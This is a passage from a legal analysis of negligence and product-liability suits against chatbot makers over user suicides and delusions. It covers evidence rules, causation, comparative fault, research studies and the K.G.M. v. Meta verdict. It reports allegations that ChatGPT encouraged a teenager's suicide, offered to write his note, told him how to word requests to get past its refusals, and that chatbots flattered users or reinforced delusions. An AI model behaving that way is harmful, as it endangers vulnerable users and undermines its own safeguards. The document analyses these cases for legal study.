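Industry custom deserves less weight for chatbots than for trucks. A few companies dominate the chatbot market, and most of their safeguards for long conversations are less than two years old. If common practice determined which precautions were reasonable, these companies could set their own legal standard by all doing little. OpenAI may be able to show that other companies also lacked parental alerts when Adam Raine died, but that would not show that alerts were too burdensome to provide.

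As more companies adopt safeguards, plaintiffs will find it easier to use industry custom as evidence. An operator that launches a companion chatbot in 2027 without any crisis classifier will struggle to argue that one was impractical. A small company could still argue that it cannot afford a review team like OpenAI's, though it may be able to buy a classifier from another company.

### Whether a later fix can count against the company

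OpenAI improved its safeguards soon after the first deaths became public, and families want to tell jurors about it. The law restricts this evidence because a company may hesitate to make its product safer if a jury will treat the change as an admission of fault, and because an improvement made in August does not prove that the company was careless not to make it in April.

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs cannot prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning by pointing to safety measures taken after an injury. They may use those measures for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible, but only if the company disputes its feasibility. OpenAI could therefore keep much of this evidence out by conceding that better safeguards were possible and arguing only that it acted reasonably without them.

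Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code also bars the use of later fixes to prove negligence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict product liability, so the jury could hear that the manufacturer had switched from aluminium to stronger iron for a gearbox after an accident. The court doubted that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a fix out of one trial.

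The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product therefore affects what evidence jurors will hear. If Judge Schulman allows strict liability claims, the families in San Francisco can use OpenAI's later improvements to help prove a defect. If he allows only negligence claims, they can't use those improvements to prove negligence and will need another reason to introduce them. In the Soelberg case, Judge Seeborg would apply the stricter federal rule, which limits such evidence in product claims too, so two juries could hear different evidence about the same model.

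Both rules cover only measures taken after the injury. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, after Adam Raine's death but six months before the death of the Habib family's son, so in the Habib case the update is ordinary evidence of what OpenAI already knew how to do. The rules also don't usually cover changes by other companies, so a plaintiff suing OpenAI could point to what Character Technologies or Anthropic did.

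Even if jurors hear about a fix, they have to decide when a careful company would have made it. OpenAI said that GPT-5, launched in August 2025, gave unsuitable replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. Adam Raine had died four months earlier. OpenAI can say that the improvement depended on research it had not finished when he died. Its internal schedules and test results would show whether that is true or whether it could have made the improvement sooner by giving the work priority.

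## Whether the chatbot's behaviour caused the harm

A developer that carelessly left out a precaution is liable only if the omission caused the injury. In suicide cases, causation may be the hardest element to prove, because the user made the final decision, often after years of distress, and can no longer explain it.

### Factual cause and legal cause

A court usually decides factual causation by asking whether the harm would still have happened if the defendant had acted carefully. If a customer faints on a shop's icy steps and would have fallen on dry ones too, the ice did not cause the fall.

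California juries ask whether the defendant's carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a drowning case, as authority for this test. Under the standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the factor must be "more than a remote or trivial factor" but need not be the only cause. An optional sentence adds that conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges leave that sentence out when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm. In most other cases, the plaintiff must still show that the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct.

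Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant can't escape liability just because some other condition or event was also a substantial factor in the harm, so depression and a chatbot can both be causes of the same death. A defendant must also take people as it finds them, so OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the same replies would not have harmed a less vulnerable user. But it would pay only for the harm it added. Jurors can't divide a death in that way, but in the suit by the man with bipolar disorder, they would have to separate the alleged worsening from the illness he already had.

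The plaintiff must show that the chatbot's behaviour more likely than not caused the harm. If a family convinces the jury only that there was a 40% chance that better replies would have saved their son, they recover nothing.

### Suicide as an act that breaks the chain

Courts also require a legal cause, meaning a link between the carelessness and the harm that is close enough to justify liability. A later event that breaks this link is called a superseding cause. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as one, reasoning that the person's choice to die, rather than the earlier carelessness, was responsible for the death.

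Under a jury instruction quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co* (1978), suicide is "an independent intervening force" if the defendant's carelessness left the person able to understand and control the act, and the defendant is not liable for the death. The main exception is that the defendant may be liable if the carelessness caused "an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide". The torts scholar William Prosser took a similar view of people whose insanity stops them from realising what they are doing, in a passage quoted in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Little v. Chicago Hoist & Body Co* (1965).

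California makes another exception for defendants who meant to cause serious distress. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a widow and her children alleged that the defendants' threats and accusations had driven her husband to suicide. The California Court of Appeal held that a defendant with that intent can be liable even if the person who died was still in control of their actions.

The exception for uncontrollable impulses would fit a user whom a chatbot had led into psychosis fairly well, but not a teenager who discussed suicide for months, because planning suggests that the teenager could control the impulse. *Tate* is little help to a plaintiff who argues that the chatbot's behaviour worsened during the conversation, since nobody at the company intended the replies.

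The families have a better argument based on hospital cases. A hospital that knows a patient is suicidal can't claim that the suicide was an unforeseeable event that broke the chain of causation, because preventing it was part of the hospital's job. OpenAI likewise built its crisis safeguards because some users are suicidal. If running those safeguards carelessly is negligent, it is because a user may die by suicide, so it would be strange to excuse the company when one does. OpenAI would answer that, unlike a hospital with its patients, it has no special relationship with its users.

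The traditional "suicide rule" was still the prevailing approach in October 2025, but more courts were abandoning it, according to the torts blog post *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis* (2025). In the case that prompted the post, the Nevada Supreme Court declined to adopt the rule as a complete defence to medical malpractice claims.

The Washington Supreme Court's decision in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) is closer to the chatbot cases. Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide using a product they had bought from Amazon. Their families alleged that Amazon had known of such deaths since 2018, kept selling the product and recommended related items to people who viewed it. The court held that suicide is not automatically a superseding cause and that a jury should decide whether it was a foreseeable result of Amazon's sales practices. Justice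 Salvador Mungia agreed with the outcome but would have gone further, writing that people choose suicide under duress from overwhelming pain, so the choice isn't "voluntary" in the legal sense. A month later the Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, let similar claims against Amazon proceed.

Neither decision binds Judge Schulman, and both courts ruled only on whether the complaints were legally adequate. The comparison with Amazon can help either side. Amazon supplied the physical means of death, which OpenAI did not, but Amazon never talked to the buyers about whether to live.

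OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that its model caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, bars that defence for companies that developed or used the AI system. OpenAI may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame the user.

### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

OpenAI set out its defences on 25 November 2025. It called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts "for several years before he ever used ChatGPT". The company also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he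 wrote in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

OpenAI also blamed the way Adam used ChatGPT. It said he had bypassed the safeguards, and that its terms prohibit doing so, using ChatGPT for self-harm, or using it under 18 without a parent's consent. It called his use unauthorised and relied on a clause limiting its liability, as Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reported.

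The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing. He said OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life, when, the family alleges, ChatGPT gave him a pep talk and offered to write a suicide note.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Adam's years of suicidal thoughts are good evidence that he was at high risk without ChatGPT, and they make it harder to show that he would otherwise have lived. But most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide, and the thoughts alone don't explain why he died in April 2025. The allegations about the final hours are relevant to that question because no parent, teacher or doctor appears to have spoken to him between those replies and his death.

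The significance of the more than 100 referrals depends partly on when ChatGPT gave them. If, for example, it gave 90 before March and ten in the last six weeks, when Adam was writing far more messages and describing suicide attempts, that would support the family's case that the safeguards had weakened. A referral also does less good if the same reply contains the information the user wanted, as the Raines allege happened in January.

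### How a jury could divide the blame

Since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), California juries have divided responsibility by percentage, and an injured person's own carelessness reduces their damages without eliminating them. The California Supreme Court extended this rule to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). In a wrongful death suit, the dead person's share of the fault reduces what the family receives.

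Suppose a jury values a family's losses at $10 million, including $8 million for grief and other non-economic losses, which have no market price. It assigns 60% of the fault to the chatbot company, 30% to the user and 10% to a clinic that ignored a warning. The user's share reduces the total the family can recover to $7 million. California makes each defendant pay only its own share of the non-economic loss, so the company owes $4.8 million for that part. The family can collect the remaining $1.4 million of economic loss from either defendant. The company would therefore pay up to $6.2 million.

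Juries hold a minor to a lower standard than an adult, that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience. The first eight San Francisco suits involve the deaths of five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI can more easily blame the adults for pushing past a refusal. It could also argue that a teenager's parents were careless, which would reduce the parents' damages for their own loss.

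Some courts refuse to blame a suicidal person for the act that the defendant was supposed to prevent. The New Jersey Supreme Court took that position in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), where a hospital tried to use its patient's conduct as a defence. A California court that accepted the comparison between OpenAI and a hospital might do the same. Justice Mungia, by contrast, would leave the division of fault to the jury.

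Misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if the maker could not have foreseen it and it was a superseding cause of the harm. Mock and colleagues' tests show that a maker can foresee teenagers arguing with refusals. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT itself told Adam which kind of explanation would get him an answer. If it did, a jury may find it difficult to blame him for giving that explanation.

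The terms of use look like a weaker defence. California lets minors cancel most contracts they make, and OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT. A ban on using the product for self-harm is also hard to reconcile with a safeguard that invites people to discuss their suicidal thoughts and offers them support. The terms may be a stronger defence against a claim by an adult who understood them.

### Whether the worsening made a difference

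What a plaintiff has to prove depends on what the company did wrong. If the company was careless to let a 14-year-old have intimate conversations with the chatbot at all, the jury compares what happened with what would have happened without those conversations. If its fault was letting its safeguards weaken, the jury instead considers what would have happened if the chatbot had still answered in April as it had in December. In this second comparison, the user's illness, family and chatbot stay the same, and only the later replies differ.

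A family must therefore show more than that someone talked to ChatGPT for months and then died. A claim based on drift fails if the replies were equally bad in the first week, although the family could still sue over the original design. The claim also fails if the replies grew worse only after the user had firmly decided on suicide, or if the change did not contribute to the death, such as excessive praise for the user's poems.

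A company also can't defeat the claim merely by proving that the user was already ill, because the user would have been ill whether or not the chatbot's behaviour worsened. The plaintiff still has to persuade the jury that, despite the illness, the harm would probably not have happened if the chatbot had kept behaving well.

#### A full transcript

A complete, timestamped record of the conversation can show whether the user first mentioned a plan before or after the replies that supposedly encouraged it. The most useful passage would be one where the user reacts to a reply, for instance by writing that they had meant to tell their mother but now would not.

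Even a full transcript omits whatever the user never mentioned, such as an argument at school. It also doesn't establish the user's reasons, because they may credit the chatbot with a decision they had already made, or stop mentioning people who mattered more.

#### An earlier safe reply to a similar message

If ChatGPT answered a user's statement about suicide with concern and a crisis line in December, but answered a similar statement from the same user with encouragement in April, the family can use the December reply to show that the product was capable of a safer response. If the user talked to a parent after the December exchange, that is also some evidence that a safe reply could change what the user did.

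This comparison is weak because other things changed between the two dates. The user may have been more desperate in April. OpenAI may also have updated the model in the meantime, and a change caused by an update is not drift. Similar messages can also mean different things after four more months of conversation.

#### A replay with the safeguards on

An expert could feed the conversation into the same model up to the critical message, restore the safeguard that had weakened, and see what the model writes. Researchers have shown that this can change a reply. Because a model's replies vary between runs, the expert should repeat the test many times. If the model encouraged the user in 600 of 1,000 runs without the safeguard and in 20 of 1,000 with it, the family would have strong evidence that the safeguard would have prevented the reply.

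A replay cannot go much further than that one reply, because the user would have responded differently to a safer answer. The figures also describe the chance of a bad reply, not of a death. A family would need OpenAI to provide a stored copy of GPT-4o, because the company withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The jury still has to infer from this evidence what a distressed person would have done otherwise, as it does when a hospital fails to watch a patient. The inference is most persuasive when the transcript shows that the person hesitated shortly before the harmful reply and nothing else intervened.

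### Trials, surveys and case reports

Expert evidence on causation usually addresses whether something can cause a type of harm (general causation) and whether it did so in the person concerned (specific causation). The best evidence of general causation is a randomised trial, because random assignment should make the groups alike except for the chatbot they use. No published trial appears to have assigned suicidal people to a chatbot whose behaviour worsens, and no ethics board would allow one, so experts have to reason from trials of milder effects.

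#### Randomised trials

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy. The 210 participants were adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them could use Therabot while the rest were on a waiting list. In the Therabot group, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% and anxiety symptoms by 31%, larger improvements than in the waiting group. Some of the improvement may have come from receiving attention, however, and staff supervised the conversations, so the trial is stronger evidence that a carefully designed therapy chatbot can help than that ChatGPT does.

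In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching videos. They measured short-term feelings, so their results don't rule out dependence after months of use.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Fang and colleagues, reports a larger, four-week trial. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. Discussing personal subjects made people slightly lonelier than free conversation did, but also somewhat less emotionally dependent. Across the groups, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, the researchers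 did not decide how much each person used it, so lonely people may have used it more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one. Participants typically used it for about five minutes a day, compared with the nearly four hours alleged in *Raine*.

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's manner more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In two experiments, 1,604 people received either flattering or more balanced replies about personal conflicts, including real ones from their own lives. Those who received flattery became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more. Because only the style of reply differed, this is good evidence that replies can change a person's intentions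 within one conversation. However, the experiments involved ordinary quarrels and do not show that a chatbot can cause a delusion or a suicide.

#### Surveys

In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people. Those who used AI daily had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. AI may have contributed to the symptoms, or depressed people may have turned to it for help.

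Even if the link were entirely causal, it would be too weak to prove most individual cases. If exposure multiplies a risk by R, the share of cases among exposed people that the exposure caused is roughly:

(R − 1) ÷ R

If a chatbot's behaviour multiplies the risk of harm by 1.3, it accounts for about 23% of the harm among users exposed to it. That share exceeds one half only when the risk more than doubles. In the 1995 appeal in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a federal court applying California law required statistical evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk, because the plaintiffs had no other proof that it had caused their particular injuries. A family with a revealing chat transcript would depend much less on such figures.

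People also report benefits that do not appear in lawsuits. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers had no comparison group and could not check what those students would otherwise have done.

#### Case reports

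Søren Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use had possibly harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions (*Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, 2026). The true number could be higher, because doctors don't always ask about chatbots, or lower, because a delusional patient may talk to a chatbot without being harmed by it.

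In *"You're Not Crazy"*, Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs show the chatbot encouraging this belief. She had also slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The logs make it plausible that the chatbot was a substantial factor, but they can't show that she would have stayed well without it.

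Pierre told Psychiatric Times (2026) that by the end of 2025 he knew of at least ten suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, involving seven suicides. Such counts cannot establish general causation. At the world average suicide rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Techdirt's *Human Problems* similarly calls AI the latest "technological scapegoat" for deaths with complex causes. Complex causes are a good reason to distrust a claim based only on timing, but they do not rule out liability under the substantial-factor test.

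The research supports the claim that a chatbot's replies can influence what people believe and intend, for better or worse. It does not show how often a chatbot's worsening behaviour leads to a death. A plaintiff's expert could fairly use the research to explain how the harm might have happened, but would need the user's own history to argue that it happened that way.

### How a Los Angeles jury dealt with mixed causes

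A jury faced similar problems in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the first of the coordinated social media cases to reach a verdict. Fortune (2026) reported that the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom her lawyers called Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at six and was on social media "all day long" as a child. She alleged that the apps had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google as defendants.

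Both companies asked Judge Kuhl to end the case without a trial, arguing that Kaley could not separate harm caused by their design from harm caused by what other people had posted. In a Los Angeles County Superior Court order dated 5 November 2025, Kuhl refused, finding enough evidence for a jury to decide the case. Kaley had testified that features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback harmed her, and an expert was prepared to testify that such features could cause injuries like hers. Kuhl agreed with Google that causation was complex but left it to the jury. She also pointed to evidence that "the manner in which Instagram interacted with K.G.M. over time" had contributed to the injury, even if Kaley had first joined for the content.

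Allyn (2026), in *Jury holds Meta and Google liable*, reports that the companies argued at trial that no science proved social media causes mental illness, and that Kaley's difficulties had other causes. The jurors did not have to rule out those other causes. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, they had to decide whether the company was negligent in designing or operating the platform, and then whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm. They answered the same two questions about Instagram, and separate ones about the failure to warn. Waughn (2026), in *Meta and Google verdict offers roadmap for future liability claims*, points out that the companies could be liable even if Kaley's surroundings caused some of her injuries.

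On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found for Kaley on each question. MLex reported that each vote was ten to two, according to her lawyers. California requires nine of twelve votes in a civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million to punish the companies. Jurors held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, so Meta owed $4.2 million in all and YouTube $1.8 million, according to figures in the National Law Review's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube* (2026). That split left no share of responsibility for Kaley, her family or the companies that had settled.

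On 9 June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left the full $6 million award in place. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", as Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and Google said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). No appeals court appears to have ruled yet. In August Kuhl again left causation to a jury in a social media addiction case, as MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026) reported.

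Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies can take some encouragement from this verdict, because the jury found causation without scientific agreement and even though Kaley's problems had several possible sources. But Kaley was alive to describe what the apps had done to her, and the causal chain from the design to her injury did not include a suicide. People who recovered from delusions can give similar evidence, whereas bereaved families must rely on chat logs and testimony from relatives and experts.

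The jurors in *K.G.M.* also had instructions not to consider content, but a jury in a drift case would have to read the chatbot's replies closely. Causation may be easier to see than it was with endless scrolling, because a transcript can show a particular reply and what the user did next. However, relying on the content of the replies also strengthens OpenAI's First Amendment defence.
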